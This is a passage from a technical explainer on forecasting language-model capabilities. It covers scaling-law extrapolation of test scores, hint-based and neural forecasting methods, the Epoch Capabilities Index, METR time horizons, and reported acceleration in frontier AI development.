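Howe's method requires a known precursor, and most of the abilities that worry people have no known precursor. For example, nobody has worked out which circuits a model needs in order to find security holes in software. Researchers could look for them in a weaker model that has some of the ability, but Barez and colleagues report that methods detailed enough to trace such circuits can take more computation than is practical for frontier models. Methods that need less computation give only a coarse picture, and many behaviours remain unexplained.

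One line of research, developmental interpretability, tries to detect changes without knowing the mechanism in advance. Its best-known tool is the local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how much room there is to change a network's weights without raising its loss. Roughly speaking, the volume of weight settings whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum shrinks as

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}$$

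If *ε* falls by a factor of ten, the volume falls by a factor of 100 when λ is 2 and by 1,000 when λ is 3. A change in λ during training can therefore indicate that the network is reorganising. Barez and colleagues find that such changes coincide with known stages of development, but that researchers have matched the two only after training and have not yet used λ to predict a transition. They say that nearly all the evidence that internal changes come before changes in behaviour is also retrospective.

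Developers also have few chances to calibrate an alarm at this scale. They typically train one frontier model at a time, with no identical runs or controls, and often change the training method for the next. In an earlier set of grokking experiments, Howe found that the alarm best at avoiding false positives in ordinary runs gave no useful warning when the training method changed.

Controls may be the easiest part to build. Barez and colleagues describe a project in which researchers removed material related to biological weapons from the training text of models with 6.9 billion weights. The models did not acquire the targeted knowledge. Training runs like these could serve as controls for an alarm. Withholding the data a model would need to learn a dangerous ability may also reduce uncertainty about that ability, though this requires knowing which data matter.

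Even a reliable alarm would come too late for many decisions. Suppose Howe's fraction held for a large model, which nobody has shown, and an ability would form on day 60 of training. The alarm would go off around day 51. The developer would have nine days to arrange tests or pause the run, but it would already have chosen the model's size and paid for most of the computation needed to reach day 60.

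## Predicting a large model's test scores from smaller models

A developer can forecast a large model's test scores before paying to train it by training a series of smaller models on the same data with the same methods and extending the trend in their scores. But small models often do no better than guessing on hard tests, which leaves no trend to extend. Most forecasting methods therefore start with a finer measurement than the score.

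### From compute to probability to accuracy

The usual method is to forecast how much probability the large model will give to the right answers, then use that to predict the share of questions it will get right.

The probability forecast works like a loss forecast. For each small model, the developer averages −ln *p* over the test's right answers, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct text. This average is the task loss. It often falls smoothly as compute grows, even while the scores are flat, so the developer can fit a power law to it:

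$$L_{\text{task}}(C) = E + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *E* is the task loss that no amount of compute removes. An S-shaped curve then turns task loss into accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = g + \frac{m-g}{1+e^{\,k(L_{\text{task}}-L_0)}}$$

The score from guessing is *g*, the highest score the curve can reach is *m*, and *L*<sub>0</sub> is the task loss at which a model's score is halfway between *g* and *m*. The constant *k* sets how steep the curve is around that point.

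For an illustration, take a test with four options per question, so that *g* is 0.25, and let *m* be 0.95, *k* be 8 and *L*<sub>0</sub> be 0.9. Measure compute in units of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, and let *E* be 0.4, *A* be 1.2 and α be 0.15. The two formulas then give:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Task loss | Typical probability of the right answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>19</sup> | 2.10 | 0.12 | 25% |
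| 10<sup>20</sup> | 1.60 | 0.20 | 25% |
| 10<sup>21</sup> | 1.25 | 0.29 | 29% |
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 1.00 | 0.37 | 47% |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.83 | 0.44 | 70% |

Between 10<sup>19</sup> and 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, the probability more than doubles while accuracy barely changes. A developer who had recorded only accuracy would have almost no basis for predicting a larger model's score.

The second step is the weaker one. If the forecast of task loss for the largest model is off by 0.05 in either direction, its predicted accuracy ranges from 63% to 76%. The prediction is even less certain if the developer has no model above 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. A gentler curve (*k* = 5, *L*<sub>0</sub> = 0.69) and a steeper one (*k* = 12, *L*<sub>0</sub> = 1.02) both match the three smallest models to within a percentage point, but for the largest model the gentler curve predicts 49% and the steeper one 89%.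 The developer can use small models to estimate how fast task loss is falling, but also needs some models that can already do part of the test to estimate what score a given task loss will bring.

### Three attempts at real tests

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's coding results as well as its loss. It recorded the forecast before training had finished and used only information available before training began. The test was HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems on which a computer runs the model's code to check it. OpenAI did without the S-shaped curve. It estimated each model's pass rate on each problem, meaning the share of attempts that work, and found that over a group of problems

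$$-\text{mean}\left(\ln \text{pass rate}\right) = a\,C^{-k}$$

It fitted *a* and *k* (a different *k* from the one above) to models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Suppose the left-hand side is 3.0 at a thousandth of the compute, which means a typical pass rate of 5%. If *k* is 0.2, the left-hand side falls to 0.75 for the full model, which means a typical pass rate of 47%.

OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's coding ability left out the 15 hardest problems, because small models almost never solve them and the logarithm of a pass rate of zero is undefined. OpenAI divided the other problems into six groups by difficulty and published a chart for one group of 23, on which the forecast was very accurate. It reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. The forecast was also of the average logarithm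 of the pass rate, while people usually quote the ordinary average. If a model passes one problem 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, its ordinary average is 50%, but converting its average logarithm back to a pass rate gives 30%. Still, this is one of very few cases in which a developer forecast performance on a task before it had the result, and it shows that such forecasts are possible even when training is opaque.

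Marin, a more open project that publishes its training recipes along with its models, has since repeated the exercise for loss. It trained a series of models called Delphi with between 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. According to the model card for *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, Marin used runs with 300 times less compute to predict the largest model's final loss to within 0.2%, and registered the forecast in advance. Marin also applies the two-step method to MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. For the second step it uses other developers' models, because Delphi's own accuracy stays near chance below about 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. This assumes that a Delphi model would get the same score as another developer's model with the same task loss. In the card, Marin claims advance registration only for the loss forecast and gives no error for the test forecasts.

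In a 2024 paper, Bhagia and colleagues used a "model ladder", a series of small models trained only to supply data for a forecast, to predict the scores of two much larger models. One had 7 billion weights and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion weights and was trained on 5 trillion. The whole ladder took about 1% of the compute used to train these two. The first step of their forecast used model size and amount of training data as separate inputs instead of combining them into compute. On four multiple-choice tests, the predictions for both models were within 2 percentage points of their actual accuracy. On another four, the average error was 6.9 points.

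Part of the larger error would have occurred with any method. Bhagia and colleagues found that accuracy on some tests was still rising and falling between the last few checkpoints of the large models, and this variation limits how precisely anyone can predict a score. They also found that a ladder with fewer models, which used less compute, gave worse predictions. They published their forecasts together with the results, so this is a backtest, but it is more informative than a single success because it covers eight tests and includes the failures.

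### How wrong answers spoil the forecast

Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict, even though these tests look like the easiest case because the model only has to rank a few options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) explains why. A model gets credit if it gives the right option more probability than any of the wrong ones, so a forecaster has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too.

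Suppose a test question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the options are Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne and Perth. A small model has hardly learned that the answer should be a city, so most of its probability goes to other words. It gives Canberra 0.02, Sydney 0.01 and the other two 0.005 each. A larger model has learned that a city comes next, and that people write about Sydney more than about Canberra. It gives Canberra 0.06, Sydney 0.09, Melbourne 0.03 and Perth 0.02. The probability of the right answer has tripled and the task loss on this question has fallen from 3.9 to 2.8, as a scaling law might predict. But the option with the highest probability counts as the model's answer, and that has changed from Canberra to Sydney, so the score on this question drops from 1 to 0.

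Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues follow the calculation of a score through its stages:

1. The model assigns a probability to the text of the right answer, out of everything it could have written.
2. The researcher divides this by the total probability of all the options, which gives the right answer's share.
3. The researcher awards a point if the right answer has the largest share.

They did this for five families of public models, with up to 13 billion weights, on twelve multiple-choice tests. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the models' results at each stage and their training compute, which would be 1 if more compute always meant a better result. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, about 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75 at the first stage, but only about 40% did at the second, and fewer at the third. The other tests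 showed the same pattern.

The weakened link with compute at the second stage matters for the dispute over whether abilities appear suddenly. An earlier paper by three of the same researchers called emergent abilities a mirage and recommended smoother scoring, including the Brier score. The later paper finds that the Brier score doesn't restore the link, because it also depends on the wrong options. A smoother score can therefore remove an apparent jump in ability without making the next model's score easier to predict.

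These correlations are for single questions, but developers mostly want the score on a whole test. If some models get the Canberra question wrong but another question right, the total may still follow a smooth curve, which is presumably why the model ladder worked as well as it did on half of its tests. Errors don't average out when models get many questions wrong for the same reason. If models of a certain size tend to choose whatever option is most common in ordinary text, for example, they will lose points on all the questions where that option is a trap. The second step of the usual method rests on an unstated assumption that the wrong options will behave in the large model as they did in the models used for the fit. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of the wrong options separately. They found that it tends to change along with the probability of the right one,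 so forecasting it may be feasible, but they don't test this.

### How often scores follow a smooth trend

A researcher can always find some tests on which the method works, so its value depends on how many there are. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to 46 tests from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, whose models had at most 6.9 billion weights. They looked for a simple relation between a model's score *y* and *x*, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text:

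$$y = a\,e^{cx} + b$$

The relation is called linear because plotting *y* against *e<sup>cx</sup>* gives a straight line. Scores on 18 of the 46 tests, or 39%, fitted the relation closely. On the other 28, Lourie and colleagues found scores that got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, fluctuated too much to follow, or showed no trend. Most of the 46 tests were standard ones.

The result can also depend on which text researchers use to compare the models. When models are trained on different data, researchers measure each one's loss, or how badly it predicts text, on the same body of text. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two datasets, a collection of web pages called C4 and another collection called RedPajama. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation for a short passage, both groups followed the same curve when the common text came from C4.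 When the common text was computer code in 100 programming languages, the models trained on C4 seemed much better at any given level of loss. On a test of answering questions in a conversation, switching the common text reversed which training data looked better. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the training data and the common text the same from one model to the next, but they often change the training data in the hope of improving the model.

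Lourie and colleagues compared ten tests that two groups of researchers had both used. The groups found different trends on three of them. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean curve in one study but went up and down in the other, which used fewer answer options and differed in other details. On a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend only because its models' losses were too similar to reveal one.

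The 39% is the share of tests that fitted one formula in one set of fairly small models, though people sometimes quote it as the share that anyone can predict. A test on which scores stay flat and then rise does not fit the linear formula, although an S-shaped curve might fit it well. Some of the tests without a trend may have been too hard for models of that size. The 18 successes are fits to known results, so some of them might also fail as forecasts. Lourie and colleagues say that better techniques may overcome the difficulties, and they advise checking that a trend exists for a particular test and set-up before relying on it.

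*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) challenges the view that predictions of test scores are unreliable. It fits accuracy directly to training compute, without an intermediate step, using models of up to 17 billion weights trained on up to 350 billion tokens. It finds that a formula with only two constants describes accuracy on several popular tests when the ratio of tokens to weights is fixed. A longer formula allows the ratio to vary.

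The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because *Revisiting the Scaling Properties* uses one consistent series of models, while Lourie and colleagues compare results across different data and set-ups. As van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues point out in *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), the direct method also fits its formula only to models that already score above chance. It helps developers plan by predicting how much better the next model will be at tasks their models have started to do, but it doesn't cover abilities that none of those models has yet.

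### Measuring abilities that small models barely have

Several groups have tried to get some signal out of models that nearly always fail. The most direct way is to let the model try again and again. If a researcher keeps sampling until the model has solved a problem *r* times and this takes *K* attempts, the estimated pass rate is

$$\hat{p} \approx \frac{r}{K}$$

with a typical relative error of about 1/√*r*. In principle, this can measure any pass rate above zero.

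Shengding Hu and colleagues (2024) applied this idea in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They found that small models improved steadily on tasks where ordinary tests showed almost no progress. They report predicting the coding performance of a model with 2.4 billion weights before training it, with an error of only 0.05%. If so, this is one of the few advance forecasts besides OpenAI's. The error was probably this small partly by luck, since two runs that differ only in their random seed can easily differ by more. The model was also small by the standards of commercial developers, even in 2024. On some tasks, performance grew faster than the fitted law predicted, so a forecast from smaller models would have been too low.

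The main obstacle is the number of attempts needed. Estimating a pass rate of one in 10,000 with a typical error of 10% takes 100 successes, and therefore about a million attempts, on each problem. The answers also have to be hard to guess. On a four-option test, a model that knows nothing succeeds a quarter of the time, and no amount of sampling can distinguish those lucky guesses from the first signs of knowledge. Even a math problem with a numerical answer can sometimes be guessed.

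Snell and colleagues (2024) instead fine-tuned small models on worked examples of the task. Fine-tuning makes an ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would, and more examples lower the required size further. Researchers can therefore fine-tune the same small models on different amounts of data, measure how the required size changes, and extrapolate to estimate the size at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning.

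They backtested the method on four standard tests, including MMLU and GSM8K, using public models whose scores had already begun to rise. In some cases, it correctly predicted whether the ability would appear in models with up to four times as much compute as the ones used for the fit. That is enough compute for a model twice as large trained on twice as much text, whereas OpenAI's coding forecast covered a factor of 1,000. Still, the method addresses the most worrying case for safety, where every existing model is at chance, and even a short-range warning is better than none. The researcher has to know which ability to look for and have examples of it to train on. To forecast whether a model could help build a weapon, for example, the researcher would have to deliberately teach a model part of the dangerous skill.

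Van Adrichem and colleagues make the test easier without changing the models. One version of their method adds the first part of a worked solution to the prompt, and another adds the whole solution with some words hidden. The hint level *H* runs from 0, the original test, to 1, the full solution without the final answer spelled out. With half the words visible, nearly all the Delphi models scored above 7% on GSM8K, including models that got almost nothing right without help.

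Accuracy rose smoothly as the hints grew, and a larger hint had much the same effect as a larger model. In its simplest form, the formula is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 c + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}$$

where *c* is the logarithm of compute to base 10. (The full version has three more constants, so that accuracy can stay flat at a floor and level off below 100%.) Suppose β<sub>1</sub> is 1.5 and β<sub>2</sub> is 6. A hint level of 0.25 then adds as much as ten times the compute, and a model with a hundredth of the compute would need half of the solution to match the large model working alone. A forecaster measures small models at many hint levels to estimate the constants, then puts in the planned compute and sets *H* to zero.

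In a third version, a stronger model helps choose each word of the answer, and *H* sets how much influence it has. This version gave the best result on Delphi. Using only models with up to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, van Adrichem and colleagues predicted the GSM8K accuracy of the largest model, which had 1,000 times as much compute, to within 3 percentage points of the true 25.9%. An ordinary curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores gave a prediction 13 points too low. Random variation between training runs affected the prediction error considerably. The average error over different sets of small models was 3.3 points when the researchers trained several models with different seeds at most sizes, and 10.2 points when they used one model per size.

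Across five combinations of models and tests, including a high-school mathematics competition and very difficult questions written by specialists, hints reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3. That comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the 21-point error comes from fitting an S-shaped curve directly to unaided accuracy, which is nearly hopeless when the small models score near zero. In one case, the curve predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%. Van Adrichem and colleagues also predicted scores more accurately than a method based on repeated attempts, but the reduction from 21 points to 4.3 doesn't show that hints are better than the two-step method with task loss.

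Their tests are also backtests, because all the models already existed and the researchers chose the formula after seeing how hinted scores behaved across whole model families, including the largest members. The method needs a correct written solution for every problem, and van Adrichem and colleagues expect these to become harder to produce as models improve. They suggest that for tasks with many steps, a hint could be the first part of a successful attempt, which the model would then finish. They have not tried this or applied hints to dangerous abilities.

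### A neural network that forecasts scores

All these methods assume that one formula describes how scores grow. The three researchers who found the 39% figure took the irregular trends as a reason to drop formulas. They and two colleagues instead trained a neural network, NeuNeu, to make the forecasts (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*). It has only 19.5 million weights and runs in a few seconds on a laptop.

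NeuNeu takes a language model's test scores from early in training and the probability the model gives each of 256,000 tokens of ordinary text. An average loss discards most of this detail. Two models can have the same average loss even if one is moderately good at everything and the other is excellent at common words and poor at rare ones. Such models may later learn different things. Hu, Pan and colleagues trained NeuNeu on 144 public training runs of models with 90 million to 1 billion weights, each with scores on 66 tests.

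The researchers then gave NeuNeu the first fifth of other runs and had it predict the scores over the remaining four fifths. Its average error was 1.99 percentage points, against 3.56 for an S-shaped curve that converted loss into accuracy, even though they gave the curve the true future loss, which a real forecaster would have to estimate. Some of the test runs were of models with up to 12 billion weights, and one model had a different design from any that NeuNeu had been trained on. On these unfamiliar models, the S-shaped curve's error was about four times as large as on familiar ones, while NeuNeu's grew much less. NeuNeu also gave ranges with its forecasts, which most of the methods described here do not, and the ranges meant to contain 80% of the results contained 77.6%.

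NeuNeu keeps most of its improvement over the S-shaped curve without the detailed probabilities. Hu, Pan and colleagues also trained a version that used only the early test scores and no information about loss. On ARC-Challenge, its average error was 1.6 points, compared with 1.4 for the full version and 3.2 for the curve. The curve didn't use the early scores of the run it was predicting, which gave NeuNeu an important advantage. The comparison would be more informative if it included the simple forecast that each score will stay at its last observed value.

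This was a backtest on finished runs. A developer couldn't use NeuNeu to forecast a large run before starting it, because the method needs the model's test scores from several earlier points in the same run. It could help a developer choose between runs that have already started, since it correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the better score 76.6% of the time. We don't know whether it would work as well on a run a thousand times larger than the ones it was trained on.

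## Extrapolating trends across released models

People outside the large AI companies have to forecast without access to a developer's small training runs, and often without knowing how much compute a model took. But they can use the public test scores and release dates of hundreds of released models. They fit a trend to this data and extend it to the next model.

### Averages and single tasks

The simplest method relates test scores directly to training compute. David Owen of Epoch AI backtested it in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), using models of eleven designs. He predicted the scores of models with about ten times the compute of the models used to fit the trend. His forecasts of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks from BIG-bench, were off by a mean of 6 percentage points. Forecasts for individual BIG-bench tasks were off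 by 18 points, which is still better than guessing.

Averaging therefore helped, but less than it would have if the errors on different tasks were independent. In that case, errors of 18 points on 23 tasks would leave the average off by less than 4 points. The two figures come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the forecasts tended to miss in the same direction.

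### A few abilities behind many scores

Compute is a poor predictor of capability across developers, because some get far more out of it than others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto address this by relating compute to a measure of general ability, and that measure to performance on the task. Their method has three steps.

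The method starts with a table of models and their scores on standard tests. The first step is to find the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what is left, and so on. Each model's values for these sums form a short list of ability scores, *S*. With 77 models from 21 families and eight tests, the first sum accounted for nearly 80% of the variation and the first three for about 97%. The first sum is an average that includes all eight tests. The second gives most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly to programming.

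The next step relates ability to compute, *C*, separately for each family *f*:

$$S \approx \theta_f \log C + \nu_f$$

Here *θ<sub>f</sub>* is the family's efficiency, meaning how much ability it gains from each tenfold increase in compute. For the first ability score, efficiency was 0.52 in Meta's Llama 2 family and 0.13 in the company's older OPT family. Within each family, ability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute.

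Finally, an S-shaped curve σ converts ability into the result *E* on the task that the forecaster cares about:

$$E \approx \sigma(\beta \cdot S + \alpha)$$

This last step can pool all the families, so the forecaster has dozens of models to work with instead of the three to five in a typical family. It also works for models whose compute is secret, because the ability scores come from public tests. Ruan and colleagues fitted the curve to weaker models and checked it on stronger ones. They report that several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth curve that they could fit using only models weaker than the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. They also report that, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they could predict precisely how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, a system that works through a task in many steps.

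But the GPT-4 prediction used GPT-4's own scores on simpler tests, which required the finished model. The method is used to estimate how good a model will be as an agent from how good it is at ordinary tests. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, forecasters also have to guess its compute and its developer's efficiency, and a new training method may change that efficiency.

The 97% figure also needs some caution, because when a table contains both very small and very large models, almost any skills that improve with size will rise together, even if they have little else in common. A developer who concentrates on one skill can break this pattern.

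### What post-training can get out of a given amount of compute

Released models differ widely in the kind and quality of their post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) therefore estimates the score that a good developer can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute, rather than a typical score.

The researchers used results for about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others themselves. For each of six tests, they fitted an S-shaped curve intended to have 98% of the models at or below it. To do this, the fitting program penalises a score above the curve 49 times as heavily as one equally far below it. At 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the curve for IFEval, a test of following instructions, is at 83%, and the curve for the hardest level of a set of mathematics problems is at 54%.

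To test whether the curves hold for newer models, Zhang and colleagues sorted the models on the public leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the curves to one period and checked them on the next. On four of the tests, the share of newer models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, too many newer models scored above the old curve, and the limit kept rising, possibly because of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

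The two-point margin can't detect a limit set too high, because a curve above every model covers 100% of them, which is only two points too many. Zhang and colleagues also used a second measure that does penalise such a curve, and it was stable on the same four tests. More important for forecasting, the later periods are only three months long, and the check covers only amounts of compute found in both periods. It is evidence that the relation between compute and attainable scores holds for a few months, but not that it extends to larger models.

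### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Longer trends run into a practical problem. A benchmark that separates the models of one year is too easy for those of two years later, and scores on its replacement are not comparable. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. It borrows a formula from item-response theory, which psychologists developed to compare people who have answered different exam questions:

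$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k_b(a_m-d_b)}}$$

The ability of model *m* is *a<sub>m</sub>*, the difficulty of benchmark *b* is *d<sub>b</sub>*, and *k<sub>b</sub>* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A computer estimates all the abilities and difficulties together from a table of scores with many gaps. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their results. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

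Suppose the best model today has an index of 150, a benchmark has a difficulty of 170, and *k* is 0.15. The model scores about 5%. If the highest index rises by 14 points in a year, the best model then scores 29%. If the forecast of the index is off by five points either way, the score could be from 16% to 46%. The index can thus give a rough forecast for a hard benchmark before scores on it have started to climb.

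Extrapolating the index has a short but fairly good record. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch used data up to December 2025 and found that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. Extending that trend from GPT-5's score in August 2025 gives 166 for September 2026. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing that month, scored 167.

The same method applied in April 2024 would have given a forecast for September 2026 that was about 17 points too low. Epoch found that progress was about 90% faster after April 2024 than before it, so the earlier trend was roughly eight points a year. The 17-point error is more than a year of progress at the new rate. The fit to earlier models could not have shown that the slope was about to change.

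### How METR calculates a time horizon

It is hard to tell from an index value what a model can do. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, expresses ability in hours of human work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defined the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

METR has skilled professionals do a range of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, no single benchmark suited both GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and the models of 2025. Kwa and colleagues therefore combined three, with tasks that take a person anywhere from a second to a working day. The models then attempt the tasks, and METR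 fits a curve to each model's results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h-\log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* is how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half.

METR first estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two values imply a shallow curve, with a *β* of about 0.4. On that curve, the model has about a 71% chance of success on a one-hour task and 43% on an eight-hour one. Its 95% horizon would be about two minutes.

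The choice of success rate therefore matters. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026), objects that 50% is a low bar and that nobody has data for 95% or 99%. He is right that a five-hour horizon doesn't mean a company can hand over five-hour jobs without checking the work. A low bar is less of a problem for forecasting if the horizons at different success rates grow at the same pace, as they roughly have on METR's benchmark.

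### One starting value, three forecasts

METR plots the horizons of record-setting models against their release dates and calculates how long the horizon takes to double. METR (2026) re-estimated these figures in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes and published three doubling times, depending on which models it included. If the horizon starts at *h*<sub>0</sub> and doubles every *T* days, then after *n* days it is

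$$h = h_0 \times 2^{\,n/T}$$

From the same 320 minutes, the forecasts for one year later are:

| Models in the fit | Doubling time | Horizon after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours |

The forecasts range from about half a working week for the slowest to more than two weeks for the fastest. The starting value is also uncertain: METR's 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes, which alone produces a range of 20 to 84 hours at the middle doubling time.

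The long trend is based on more models, but the short one is more relevant if something changed in 2024. A forecaster can't choose between them from the horizons alone. The choice also requires an opinion about why progress sped up and whether the cause will last.

In November 2026, METR published new estimates with longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives a horizon of about a working week for recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. Astra came out a little over nine months after Claude Opus 4.5. The three doubling times give horizons of 14, 24 and 49 hours for that date, and a forty-hour week lies between the two higher forecasts. The comparison is loose because the task set has changed again.

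On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, made a forecast of this kind. Her median for the best horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40. The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but she had raised her median in case progress had sped up. Within weeks METR measured about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative. By November the reported horizon was around the top of her range. One forecast can't show whether her ranges are too narrow, but her median was too low, as the faster trends would lead one to expect.

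### What changes when the tasks change

Doubling times also depend on which tasks METR uses. For Time Horizon 1.1, it increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend line steeper, so the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models were mostly the same. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It considers the new set better but doesn't claim that the old trend was a mistake.

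The larger problem has been a lack of hard tasks. To place a model on the curve, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as ones it usually completes. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, which left little data to set an upper limit on the estimate. Its estimate was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model from Anthropic, then reached "at least 16 hours", with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

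The human times for the longest tasks are also mostly estimates. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 that take eight hours or more. Errors in the estimates would shift the horizons of the newest models much more than those of older ones, which would change the slope of the trend. For much of 2026, METR could show that models had reached time horizons of a working day or more, but not whether progress was speeding up.

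### Cyberattacks and software agents

Trends for narrower skills have stopped holding sooner. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete without help. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that this length was doubling about every eight months. The institute revised its estimate to a faster rate early in 2026, and in May *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that newer models had exceeded even the revised trend. An official who planned defences around the first estimate would have expected models as capable as those of mid-2026 to arrive much later.

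A forecast for software agents was wrong in a more complicated way. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods on 38 models. They then used one with an intermediate step, much like Ruan and colleagues' method. It predicts a model's rating from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. The ratings work like chess ratings, but are based on people's votes for the better of two chatbots' answers.

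Pimpale and colleagues predicted that by the beginning of 2026, agents with little elicitation would solve 54% of SWE-bench Verified and the best agents would solve 87%. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the same model scored about 74% in a deliberately simple public agent program. The forecast for the best agents was therefore about six points too high. The forecast for simple agents was about 20 points too low, if that program is a fair match for what they meant by little elicitation. They had warned that their method ignored recent gains from using more computation when a model runs. The gap between careful and basic set-ups was about seven points, rather than the 33 they expected, so an accurate forecast required predicting the effect of the set-up as well as the models' ability.

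### Models that outsiders cannot see

Public trends also leave out whatever companies have built but not released. Between August and October 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data. METR published its report on 5 November, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises it. Since October 2025, Anthropic's own index of benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

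*Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that the data included three internal models better than any the public had seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.) These models affected the result. An earlier estimate without the newest models, in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), concedes that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that Claude Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress had not changed. Forecasters who could see only public models therefore lacked part of the evidence for a change in trend.

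How long the speed-up will last depends partly on its cause. METR is confident that faster growth in compute doesn't explain it and, with great uncertainty, attributes about 80% of it to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Outsiders can't easily judge between these explanations, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR adds that the index, which covers tasks that are easy to check, may exaggerate the real improvement.

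### Benchmarks and real work

Ramez Naam's criticism centres on this last point. In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (2026), he uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, the models manage research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools.

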